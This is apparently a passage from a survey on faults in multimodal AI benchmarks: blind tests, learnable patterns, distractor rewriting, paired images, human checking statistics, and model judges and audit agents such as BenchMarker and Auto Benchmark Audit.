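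Li and colleagues then tested three text-only baselines. Two of them, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-7B, had been used in the filter, and the third was a smaller version of the filter's Flan-T5 model. They scored 28.50%, 26.75% and 27.65% respectively, all close to chance. But the filter had just removed questions that both Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-7B had answered correctly, so the low scores are weak evidence that the remaining questions need an image. If nothing else had changed, Vicuna-7B would have scored about 32% before the filter.

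They are even weaker evidence about current models, which contain far more knowledge than the small models of 2023. When Brown and colleagues tested a multimodal model in three sizes without visual input, its scores on MMMU, the source of MMMU-Pro, rose with the size of its language model, but its scores on VSI-Bench stayed flat. A filter that relies on a model's knowledge can therefore become outdated even if the questions stay the same.

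The loose rule has the opposite fault. Ahmed and colleagues flagged a question if any of five models answered it correctly without the image:

| Type of question | Flagged | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice (2,280 questions) | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes/no (536) | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended (1,935) | 17.5% | No fixed rate |

The multiple-choice figure is lower than the guessing rate, so it is less alarming than it would look alone, but this does not mean that the questions are sound. GPT-5.5, one of the five models, gave an empty reply to 78.9% of all the blind questions, which lowered the count, and other models sometimes declined to answer. The open-ended result is more informative because a model is unlikely to produce the right words by luck.

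Asadi and colleagues use the same loose rule in B-Clean, a method for removing compromised questions from existing benchmarks. With three models, it removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The first two have five options per question, so three models guessing independently would have removed 49% of their questions. Many of the questions B-Clean removed may therefore have been sound.

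The questions left after deletion are not a fair sample either. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, even with the images, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that deletion keeps the questions on which a model's expectations favor a wrong answer.

Some of those keys may be wrong. For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 five-option questions have wrong keys, and that models match those keys only by luck. A filter that removes 75% of the questions would remove about 24 of the 50. The other 26 would make up about 10% of the remaining 250, up from 5% originally. Asadi and colleagues advise using the new scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

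A developer can tell more reliably whether models are using clues or guessing luckily by collecting more answers. Suppose five models each answer a four-option question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Guessing would produce an average of five correct answers out of 20. If the answers were independent, it would produce 11 or more only about 0.4% of the time. Repeated answers from one model are rarely fully independent, so the true false-alarm rate would be higher, but still far below that of the "any of five" rule.

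### Training a model on the test

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer. It may miss patterns that a model would learn from practice, such as the position of books in CV-Bench. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a text-only model on their own test before releasing it. Their procedure uses cross-validation, which keeps the questions used for training separate from those used for scoring:

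1. Divide the questions at random into five groups.
2. Train Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions, options and keys in four of the groups.
3. Give it the fifth group without the keys, and record the probability it assigns to each key. If the answer is a number, record how close the model comes.
4. Start again from the original model with a different group held out, until every question has a score.

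The original model is also scored before any training. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model learned from patterns in the test, rather than what it already knew. The whole process takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
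| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains from training use question templates. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both close to chance. Training added 13.6 points to the first score and only 5.4 to the second, a difference that a normal blind test would not have shown.

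The VSI-Bench result is fairly stable. Several questions can be about the same room, so the model might have learned facts about that room from the training groups. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in one group, the gain fell only to 17.0 points. The CV-Bench gain is less certain, varying from about 13 to 18 points between runs.

GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so the weak result on MMMU doesn't mean that its questions need them. Qwen2-7B learned little from the other questions, which suggests that success without images on MMMU comes mainly from knowledge. That conclusion depends somewhat on the measure. If Brown and colleagues count how often the model's first choice is right, instead of using the probability of the correct answer, the gain is 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. They also point out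 that a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

Learnable patterns in a benchmark can make a model's vision appear to have improved. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a multimodal model, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

To reduce the problem, the researchers wrote filters for each type of question and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The filters targeted predictable answers, such as the size of an object that is close to the average for its kind. On the remaining questions, called VSI-Bench-Debiased, the trained model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with them fell from 57.1 to 48.7. This widened the gap between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the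 gap at 12.4 on average, so it widened because of which questions the filters removed.

An automatic version removed the most predictable questions in batches, measuring the rest again after each batch, and widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The hand-made version barely changed the gap for models that had already scored low without the videos.

The filters also changed what the benchmark covers. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore present the smaller set as a separate test rather than a replacement. They did not repeat the training procedure on it, so some learnable patterns may remain and the deletions may have created new ones.

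Removing the 100 MMMU questions that had become most predictable after training changed the gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by random deletion. This is only weak evidence that MMMU has few learnable patterns, because the same model's gap had hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

Language models can also produce such patterns, because a model that writes thousands of questions from one prompt can repeat itself. Asadi and colleagues list question writers' habits among the likely clues for answering without the image. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it outscored leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

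### Rewriting the options

Deleting questions shrinks the benchmark, so some developers rewrite the answer options instead. As described earlier, Zang and colleagues' new distractors for music questions reduced text-only models' accuracy to about chance, but rewriting the options doesn't always work as well.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took particular care with the wording of wrong answers in *OmniVCBench*, a test on figures from cell biology papers. They collected wrong answers that models had given to open questions, then had a language model rewrite them to match the correct answer in sentence structure, level of detail and length. Each item has five of these distractors. On a sample of 300 items, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with the figure and 34.7% without it, about twice the 16.7% expected from guessing. Two smaller models scored as well without the figure as with it.

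Matching the style of the options doesn't stop a model from using prior knowledge. A model that has learned how a protein usually behaves can often guess what an experiment found without seeing the image.

The length rule may itself create a clue. Each distractor has to be between 0.95 and 1.25 times as long as the key, so most distractors are likely to be longer. If their lengths were spread evenly and independently over that range, the key would be the shortest of the six options (5/6)⁵ ≈ 40% of the time, and a model could score 40% by always choosing the shortest. The actual lengths may be distributed differently, but a range centred on the length of the key would avoid the risk.

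### Pairing one question with two images

A more thorough remedy is to ask the same question about two images that require different answers. Suppose one photograph of the bus stop shows a folded umbrella, another shows an open one, and the question for both is "Is the umbrella open?" A model that relies on the text has no basis for changing its answer, so it will be right about one photograph and wrong about the other. If it earns a point only for answering correctly both times, it scores zero.

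Using the same question and options for images with different correct answers counters any giveaway in the wording. A wrong option for one image is also correct for another, so it can't be absurd. In 2017, VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, already paired questions with images that led to different answers, according to Brown and colleagues.

*NaturalBench* (2024) combines pairing with strict scoring. Each test sample has two images and two questions whose answers differ between the images. Three measures give credit for answering one question correctly about both images, both questions about one image, or both questions about both images. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions succeeds 25% of the time on the first two measures and 6.25% on the third.

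The developers also used captions and language models to make these questions. According to *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), which uses the benchmark, they started with images and captions that leading models had failed to match. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two images.

Without the images, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on NaturalBench, as expected from the benchmark's design. The models tested with images always did better on two questions about one image than on one question about two images. This suggests that they tended to repeat an answer when the question stayed the same, a tendency that ordinary scoring can hide.

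Pairing deals only with clues in the text. If the farther object is higher in both photographs, a model can still use height alone to answer a question about distance. Wrong answer keys also affect results more under strict scoring. If each combination of question and image has a 5% chance of a wrong key, and the errors are independent, 18.5% of the groups of four have at least one wrong key, and a model that reads every picture correctly would get no credit for those groups.

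A writer who has only captions must also choose questions carefully, because a caption may leave out something that is in the photograph. If only one of two captions mentions a litter bin, the answer to "Is there a litter bin?" may still be yes for both photographs. The umbrella question is safer because the answer can appear in both captions, as "folded" in one and "open" in the other.

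## What do human checkers catch, and what do they miss?

Blind tests can find questions that don't need the image, but a model that can't see the picture can't tell whether the answer key is true. Developers usually leave that to people, and then describe the benchmark as "human-verified". The term covers several kinds of check, which expose different faults:

| What the checkers do | Faults they can expose | Faults they can miss |
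|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a displayed key | Clearly false keys, unclear wording | Keys that look right at a glance, other correct options |
| Answer before seeing the key | Wrong keys | Details that the checker also overlooks |
| Answer from the stated evidence alone | Missing evidence | Contrary evidence elsewhere |
| Answer independently of one another | One person's slips, ambiguous wording | Mistakes they share |
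| Review batches so that developers can improve the prompt | Faults that recur | One-off errors, such as a miscount |
| Review items picked out by models' results | Giveaways, correct answers marked wrong | Wrong keys that models also choose |

The counting question about the bus stop shows how a checker's task can affect which errors they catch. A checker who only has to decide whether "one" is right sees the woman at once and may approve the key, while one who has to count the people must look round the whole picture and is more likely to find the half-hidden man.

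### Approving a key or answering first

Chen and colleagues had human annotators review 3,000 TOC-Bench items, showing them the answer key along with the video, question and options. The annotators could repair small faults, so some of the 2,323 items they kept were originally faulty, and the 23% they removed understates how often the pipeline produced faulty items.

Chen and colleagues also had people answer the finished items using the video and the question, but not the object tracks the answer keys were based on. These viewers scored 89.3% overall. They scored only 75.4% on questions about whether an object had left the frame or something had blocked it, like the one about the dog and the van, where guessing would score 50%. The viewers may have made mistakes, or the annotators may have approved some wrong keys, and we can't distinguish the two from the score alone.

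In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) also saw the marked answers while judging them, but they checked every item in their benchmark. The benchmark has 2,000 questions about 500 film clips. A language model wrote the questions from captions of the pictures and sound. Half of the questions contain a false detail that the test-taker should reject, such as a blue polo shirt when the shirt in the clip is maroon. The researchers watched each clip with the sound on and rated how clear the question was, how correct the marked answer was and how accurate the stated time was, each from 1 to 4.

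In their first pass, Nguyen and colleagues flagged 198 items (9.9%) because the answer was wrong or the supposedly false detail was not false. After discussion, they dismissed 133 of the flags as too strict and edited 63 items (3.15% of the total). They report an average correctness rating of 3.91 out of 4 and found all 1,000 false details valid, but they calculated these figures after making the repairs and raising the scores of the items they had cleared. The validity rate had to be 100% because they had either repaired each invalid detail or reversed the verdict on it.

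A low clarity score did not lead to a second check. Three items kept a clarity score of 2, which the rating guide defines as several possible readings or more than one plausible option.

People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring, so showing checkers the key could make them miss errors. No controlled experiment seems to have measured this effect for benchmark questions. The closest evidence comes from MuseBench, where Fan and colleagues verified every question by hand before testing any models. When experts later answered 320 of the questions with the key hidden, the review led to changes in 17 keys. Hiding the key may have helped, but this review also involved more people per question, and the expert who settled disagreements could accept additional answers.

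In a separate exercise, experts rated 90 MuseBench questions with the key highlighted, and the average ratings were all above 4 out of 5. The experts were rating the questions rather than answering them, so comparing these results doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the key either.

There is also some evidence that people don't simply approve what a model suggests. *GAMEPLAYQA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark about videos of multiplayer games. Gemini 3 Pro proposed 3,632 labels for what the players did and what happened around them. Four graduate students deleted 31.1% of these, edited 42.7% and accepted 26.2% unchanged. Another annotator then adjusted about 12% of the labels, so the first review had left errors. Nobody labelled the same videos from scratch for comparison, so it isn't clear how far the suggestions influenced the students.

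A proper experiment would be fairly easy to run. A developer could give some valid items wrong answer keys, show the keys to a random half of the annotators, and compare how many of the planted errors each group finds. This would also measure how many errors the checkers miss, which few developers know.

Checkers who have to choose an answer themselves, as the SEED-Bench annotators did, may not look for a second correct option once they have found one. The listeners who checked MuChoMusic had to mark every option that answered the question, which makes a second correct answer much easier to find.

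### Answering from the stated evidence

An answer in the key can be true even if nobody could work it out from the evidence meant to support it. Guo and colleagues checked for this in SSMNBench, a benchmark of human-written questions about scenes filmed by four cameras. Annotators marked the view or views needed to answer each question, and reviewers then saw only the question and those views. If the reviewers could not answer confidently, the team changed or removed the question.

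This check misses contrary evidence in views the reviewers don't see. Suppose one camera faces the bus stop and the timetable hides the man completely. A reviewer who sees only that view will confidently count one person, while a camera behind the bus stop shows two.

Guo and colleagues also tested five people who had written none of the questions, and the results suggest that such cases are uncommon. With the marked views, the five scored 93.8% on questions that need one view and 93.0% on those that need several. With two more views, their scores fell to 93.3% and 92.5%. Accuracy at counting people fell more, from 90.3% to 87.0%. The extra views may have shown people missing from the marked ones, or made it harder to avoid counting someone twice.

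### Finding faults that recur

Experts can also look for faults that recur across many questions, so that developers can prevent them. Fan and colleagues did this separately for each of MuseBench's four art forms. In each round, a model wrote a trial batch and experts passed or failed a sample of the questions. The researchers listed any new kinds of fault, added rules against them to the prompt and generated the questions again.

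In the questions about games, fixing one fault caused another. The first prompt produced abstract questions about "design intent", some with no settled answer. The second required every question to name the game and a specific design choice, so a model could answer from what it already knew about the game, without watching the clip. The third banned proper nouns and required each question to refer to something that could be seen or heard.

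Work on the game questions stopped after reviewers went three rounds in a row without finding a new kind of fault. Familiar faults could still be common, and measuring how common they are requires a separate sample of the finished questions.

The severe errors in about 9% of an early draft also need careful interpretation. Among the 5,000 questions, the experts recorded these faults:

- 175 keys that pointed to nonexistent options
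- 60 questions with a list of options in the wording that didn't match the real options
- 37 questions that should have had several correct answers but had none
- 99 sets of options that all began with the same 50 characters
- 85 sets with duplicate options

A program could find nearly all of these. No category covers answer keys that the clip contradicts, so the 9% doesn't estimate how many keys were false. The later review with hidden keys is much better evidence of how many were.

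Model results can help reviewers decide where to look. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* introduces PoVisLE, a Polish benchmark with 2,366 questions written by people. A second annotator reviewed every question, and the annotators also received sheets with the results of 11 models on three tests:

1. The models received the image and the options without the question. If more than about 60% of the answers were correct, the annotators considered harder distractors, more options or an open-ended question.
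2. The models received the question without the image. Annotators rewrote or removed questions that the models could still answer.
3. The models answered open-ended questions, and annotators looked for correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected.

The third test can reveal correct wordings that the question's author didn't think of. But some rejections were intentional. PoVisLE tests Polish spelling as well as knowledge, so the name of the Warsaw Uprising is marked wrong if its capital letters are wrong.

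These sheets won't help annotators spot a wrong answer key if the models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Annotators also revise questions that the 11 models answer too easily, so PoVisLE may be slightly harder for those models than for models that played no part in the review. The 11 models were among those chosen for the final evaluation.

### What agreement measures

Papers often report how much their checkers agree, as evidence that the review was reliable. Simple percentages can be misleading because two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, allows for this:

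κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person gives each verdict. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two checkers each approve 95% of the items. They would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them by chance alone. If they agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16. Each checker rejects 5% of the items, but they both reject only 1%.

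In the hidden-key study, the two experts agreed on 86.9% of the MuseBench questions with one correct answer, with a kappa of 0.79. Their agreement ranged from 80.0% on games to 92.5% on film and television. For the 90 questions that experts rated with the key visible, AC2, a measure related to kappa, was 0.855. The experts therefore gave similar ratings, but both could have rated a question highly even if its key was wrong.

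High agreement can mean that checkers overlook the same errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and each of two checkers overlooks 15 of these and never rejects a correct key. If they overlook errors independently, both will miss about 4 or 5 wrong keys, and they will disagree on about 21 items. If both overlook the same 15, perhaps because each of those pictures contains a half-hidden person, they will agree on all 1,000 items, but both will miss 15 wrong keys instead of 4 or 5.

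Disagreement between checkers can point to doubtful questions. When Wang and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a question, they discussed it and took a majority vote if they still couldn't agree. A vote produces a verdict, but a question that careful people still disagree about after discussion may well have more than one defensible answer. Neuhaus and Hein left such cases out of their corrected version of POPE.

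### How many items should people check?

Careful checking is slow, so many developers check only a sample. Wang and colleagues sampled 120 questions, spread evenly across question types. Annotators checked whether each question had exactly one correct option and whether it tested what its type was supposed to test. They found faults in 8%, or about ten questions. Some had options that were too similar, and others relied on labels that started or ended at the wrong time.

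Another sample of 120 could easily have contained six faults or fifteen. The Wilson interval, which Fan and colleagues also use, gives a range of true rates that are consistent with the result. If the share of faulty items in a sample of *n* is *p*, the 95% limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a sample of 120 items has ten faults, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is 4.6% to 14.7%. In a benchmark the size of GameplayQA, which has 2,365 questions, that would be about 110 to 350 faulty questions.

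The real uncertainty is greater because an even spread across question types doesn't match the benchmark, which has 29 questions about counting fixed objects and 423 that link one person, object or event to another. To estimate the overall rate, a developer would have to weight each type by its number of questions.

The other reason is that faults come in clusters. A program combined the labels into questions using templates, so one label with the wrong time can spoil several questions. If a sample contains groups of *m* questions that share a label, and *ρ* is the correlation between faults within a group, it gives about as much information as

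*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent questions. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, 120 questions would be worth only 48.

Wang and colleagues argue that because fixed rules produce the questions, perfectly accurate labels would make every question correct. Accurate labels may prevent the timing errors, but some options could still be too similar, because two accurate labels can describe nearly the same thing.

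A set of items may contain faults even if checkers find none in a sample. If a share *r* of the items is faulty, the probability of finding no faults in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 300 items and a true rate of 1%, this is 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it doesn't rule out a rate of, say, 0.5%.

A developer who wants to claim that fewer than 2% of the items are faulty needs only an upper limit. The required sample depends on how many faults the checkers find:

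| Faults found | Items needed to support "under 2%" with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 3 | 386 |

The developer has to choose the sample size in advance, because checking more items until the result looks good makes a false claim more likely. The smallest sample is risky because a benchmark with a true fault rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of showing no faults in 149 items. With a sample of 850 and a limit of ten faults, the same benchmark would pass about 76% of the time.

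All these figures hold only if the checkers find every fault in the sample. If they find only 80% of faults, a sample of 149 items in which they find no faults supports a claim that the fault rate is under 2.5%, and the developer needs 186 items to claim it is under 2%.

Checking a sample doesn't fix the items outside it. If 8% of GameplayQA's questions are faulty, that is about 190 questions, and correcting the ten in the sample would leave about 180. VMCBench has the same problem, because nobody checked most of its questions.

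One solution is to publish only the items that a person has checked, as Chen and colleagues did with TOC-Bench. They left out the other 14,900 candidates that had passed the automatic filters. Some faults will still get through. If the annotators caught 90% of the seriously faulty items among the 3,000 they checked, about 75 remain in the finished set, or 3.2% of it.

If developers can trace a fault in the sample to its cause, they can also fix questions outside the sample. For example, if a label has the wrong end time, they can correct it and rebuild every question that uses it. If the changes are extensive, the old sample no longer represents the benchmark, and people need to check a new one to estimate the remaining fault rate.

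## Can models check questions that models wrote?

People rarely check every item in a benchmark, but a model can, often for less than a dollar per item. In the simplest arrangement, a judge model receives an item with a rubric (a list of rules) and reports which rules the item breaks or gives it a score, as AutoConverter's checker does. Several models can also judge the same item and vote. An agent, a model that can open files and run programs, can compare a question with its image, its answer key and the code that scores it. Developers can also use models only to choose which items people should check.

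These methods could give different results on the bus stop counting question, whose key, "one", is wrong. A judge that applies writing rules may pass it, because the wording is clear and every option is a number. A panel of models given the photograph will reject it if most of them detect the man behind the timetable. An agent might find another file in the benchmark that lists two people in the picture. If only one of three models detects the man, a majority vote keeps the wrong key, but sending every disagreement to a person gives them a chance to correct it.

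### When the checker makes the same mistake

A model that checks the question against only the caption will confirm the answer "one". Even with the photograph, it may overlook the man the question writer missed if the two models had similar training.

The most relevant measurement comes from *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which six models answered medical questions about images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the study adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers and for wrong answers that every model accepted.

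*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 language models as problem solvers and as checkers of solutions. Checking improved results most when the solver and the checker came from different model families. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself or its own family, but not from other families.

Models that write better questions may also make errors that are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Solutions from weaker models often contained contradictions, which made their errors easier to spot. Qwen3-32B is also from the same model family as the checker, which may explain part of the difference.

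Voting reduces the problem less than the number of voters suggests. The formula for questions that share a label also works for judges: if the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Three studies of text and product labelling tasks, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), used it or a similar measure:

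| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 |

If the correlation between judges is *ρ*, a panel can't be equivalent to more than 1/*ρ* independent judges, however large it is. At a correlation of 0.39 the limit is 2.6, so doubling the panel from nine judges to 18 would only raise its equivalent from 2.2 independent judges to about 2.4.

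Unanimous votes are the greatest concern, because nobody is likely to recheck those items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different model families reduces the correlation between judges but doesn't remove it. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The panel still did better than any single judge.

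Some newer models seem to share fewer errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether research reports and coding work met set requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the proportion of two models' combined errors that both made, and both made the same number of errors, a second model would repeat about 30% of the first one's errors and catch the rest. These requirements were written down, though, so the result may not extend to judging what a photograph shows, such as whether a person is half hidden.

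### BenchMarker's writing rules

Teachers have been checking multiple-choice questions for much longer than AI developers have. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns teachers' methods into a tool that uses language models to look for items that already appear online, options that give away the answer, and bad writing. The paper also surveys 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks, 23% of which reported no quality control.

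The 19 writing rules come from a 2006 study of nursing exams:

| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| A clear question | Use clear language; state the problem in the question; keep the question focused; avoid vague terms, irrelevant information, negative wording and gaps to fill in |
| Sound options | Have one best answer; make the distractors plausible; put numbers in order; avoid repeated wording, "all of the above", "none of the above" and options that combine others, such as "A and C" |
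| No giveaways | Make the options similar in length; match their grammar to the question; avoid absolute terms such as "always", logical clues and keys that combine the details most common in the other options |

The last rule would catch the question about the yellow raincoat and folded umbrella. None of the 19 rules tests whether the answer key is correct, so a question can pass them all even if a right answer to it would be scored as wrong.

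Each rule has its own prompt, with a definition, three faulty examples and three sound ones. Balepur and colleagues chose the model that agreed best with people on each rule. Educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules.

### A stricter test for shortcuts

A model that does well on a choices-only test may have inferred the question instead of using a giveaway in the options. To try to tell these cases apart, BenchMarker gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options and has each one choose an answer and guess the question. Another model compares the guessed question with the real one. The tool reports a shortcut only if, by majority vote, the models find the answer but not the question.

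For example, if the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model takes a shortcut when it chooses the can because it is the only drink, but not when it works out that the question is about recycling.

The distinction matters for TruthfulQA, a text-only test about common misconceptions. The models answered 83% of its questions from the options alone, but Balepur and colleagues classified only 6% as having shortcuts. The lower figure is fairer for a test of knowledge, but in a visual benchmark, any question the models can answer from the options alone would be faulty because it doesn't need the image.

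### How often BenchMarker's judges agree with people

Balepur and colleagues compared the judges with 8,042 human judgements, using Cohen's kappa as well as simple agreement. They also calculated how often a judge would be right if it never reported a fault:

| Check | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement if it reported no faults | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
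| Writing faults in AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Writing faults in student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 93% | 0.33 |
| Items found online | GPT-5 with Google | 71% | 46% | 0.44 |

The 82% agreement on shortcuts is close to the 84% between two people on a smaller sample, so some of the disagreement is due to how hard shortcuts are to judge. In the student exams, faults were so rare that a judge that never reported any would have agreed with people more often than Gemini did.

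The AI benchmark samples included many items that GPT-5 had flagged, so that rare faults would appear. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the reports in a benchmark with fewer faults. These judges date from 2025, and newer models may agree with people more closely.

### What BenchMarker found

Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 text-only benchmarks. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. In HellaSwag, where models wrote the wrong endings to short passages, the average item broke about eight of the 19 rules (44%). Benchmarks taken from student exams had fewer writing faults, but more of their questions were available online.

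The ten models tested averaged 75% on items with two or more writing faults and 84% on the rest. Removing the faulty items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random only swapped those two models. Removing the items found online, or those with shortcuts, did not change the ranking.

The tool also found faults that developers had introduced while trying to improve a benchmark. MMLU is a widely used test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with distractors written by language models. BenchMarker flagged a distractor as correct in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change", which mean the same thing, so knowing the physics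 doesn't help in choosing between them.

Average accuracy was 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, a gap of 16 points. If models split evenly between two correct options on the additional 12% of questions, that would explain about five of those points. This estimate is rough because the judge also makes mistakes, and MMLU-Pro gives it more distractors to misjudge, with up to ten options per question instead of four. The share of questions with implausible distractors also rose from 7% to 17%, so the new distractors weren't consistently more tempting.

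GoldenSwag, a revision of HellaSwag, also had mixed results. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share whose options didn't fit the question grammatically rose from 68% to 79%.

### Asking a model to repair the faults

Models might also be able to correct the faults that judges report. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA questions with lists of the questions' writing faults and asked for corrected versions. Before the corrections, 97% of the questions had at least two faults.

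| Model | Two or more faults after repair | No faults after repair | At least one new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 68% | 26% | 62% |

Some of the new faults may be false alarms. If each of 19 independent judges wrongly flagged 3% of sound questions, 44% of sound questions would receive at least one false report. Even so, a model that fixes one fault may introduce others, so the repaired question needs a full check, including a comparison with the image if the options have changed.

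### An agent that reads the benchmark's files

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an agent called Auto Benchmark Audit, which can look beyond the text of an item. Given a benchmark's name and web address, it works in two stages:

1. One agent downloads the files and lists where to find each question, answer key, image and scoring program.
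2. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, opens the files for one task at a time and looks for problems in the instructions, the supplied files and software, or the scoring. A wrong answer key counts as a scoring problem.

For each finding, the second agent must cite the supporting files and suggest a correction. It rates severity by whether five competent people in the field could work out what the task requires from the instructions alone. A hard but clear task has no fault. A gap in the instructions is a minor fault if an expert could fill it with some work, and a major fault if it makes the task unfair or impossible.

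The main audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was 24.7% for multimodal tasks, 42.2% for safety tasks and 13.2% for mathematics. The audit cost about 40 cents per item on MMMU-Pro, the multimodal test of academic knowledge.

One of the faults was in an MMMU-Pro question that asks whether a painting was made for a royal palace, a religious institution, a private home or a civic building. The key is "royal palace", but the agent identified the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, a fresco made for the Dominican convent of San Marco in Florence. A human reviewer agreed that the key was wrong. The same wrong key appears in the four-option version, the ten-option version and the version that presents the question as part of an image.

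The overall rates are a poor guide to any particular benchmark because results varied widely. Among the multimodal benchmarks, the agent reported major faults in none of the 200 tasks it checked from Hyperphantasia, 62 of 501 (12.4%) from MMMU-Pro and 176 of 200 from Robo2VLM. A problem that affects a whole benchmark, such as a faulty scoring program, may count against every task. The audit excluded tests devoted to audio or video.

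### How far to trust the audit's rates

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the tool reports. Wang and colleagues measured both with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, against faults that other people had found in three tests for agents. The figures in brackets include partial matches.

| Benchmark | Known faults | Recall | Precision |
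|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (computer tasks) | 21 | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| BixBench (biology) | 24 | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 12 | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |

The precision figures are probably too low, because the lists of known faults may be incomplete. The agent also reported faults in Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers hadn't corrected. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 of these reports by hand and fully confirmed eight.

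Their manual review of 56 major faults reported in 12 leading benchmarks is a better guide to the accuracy of the headline rates. Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the faults and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the same shares held for the flagged multimodal tasks, the 24.7% rate would fall to 18% counting only full confirmations, or 22% counting partial ones too.

Those figures may be slightly too low, because the agent reported an average of 1.6 major faults per flagged multimodal task, and a task is faulty if any one of them is real. The agent also misses some faults, so if its precision were 73% and its recall 67%, the true rate of faulty tasks would be about 27%, slightly higher than the rate it reported. But deleting every flagged task would still remove many sound tasks and leave many faulty ones.

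The safety figure is much less certain. At 73% precision, the rate would fall from 42.2% to 31%, but the manual review covered 12 benchmarks and none was a safety test. Only one, MMMU-Pro, was from the multimodal group, so the evidence for that group is also limited.

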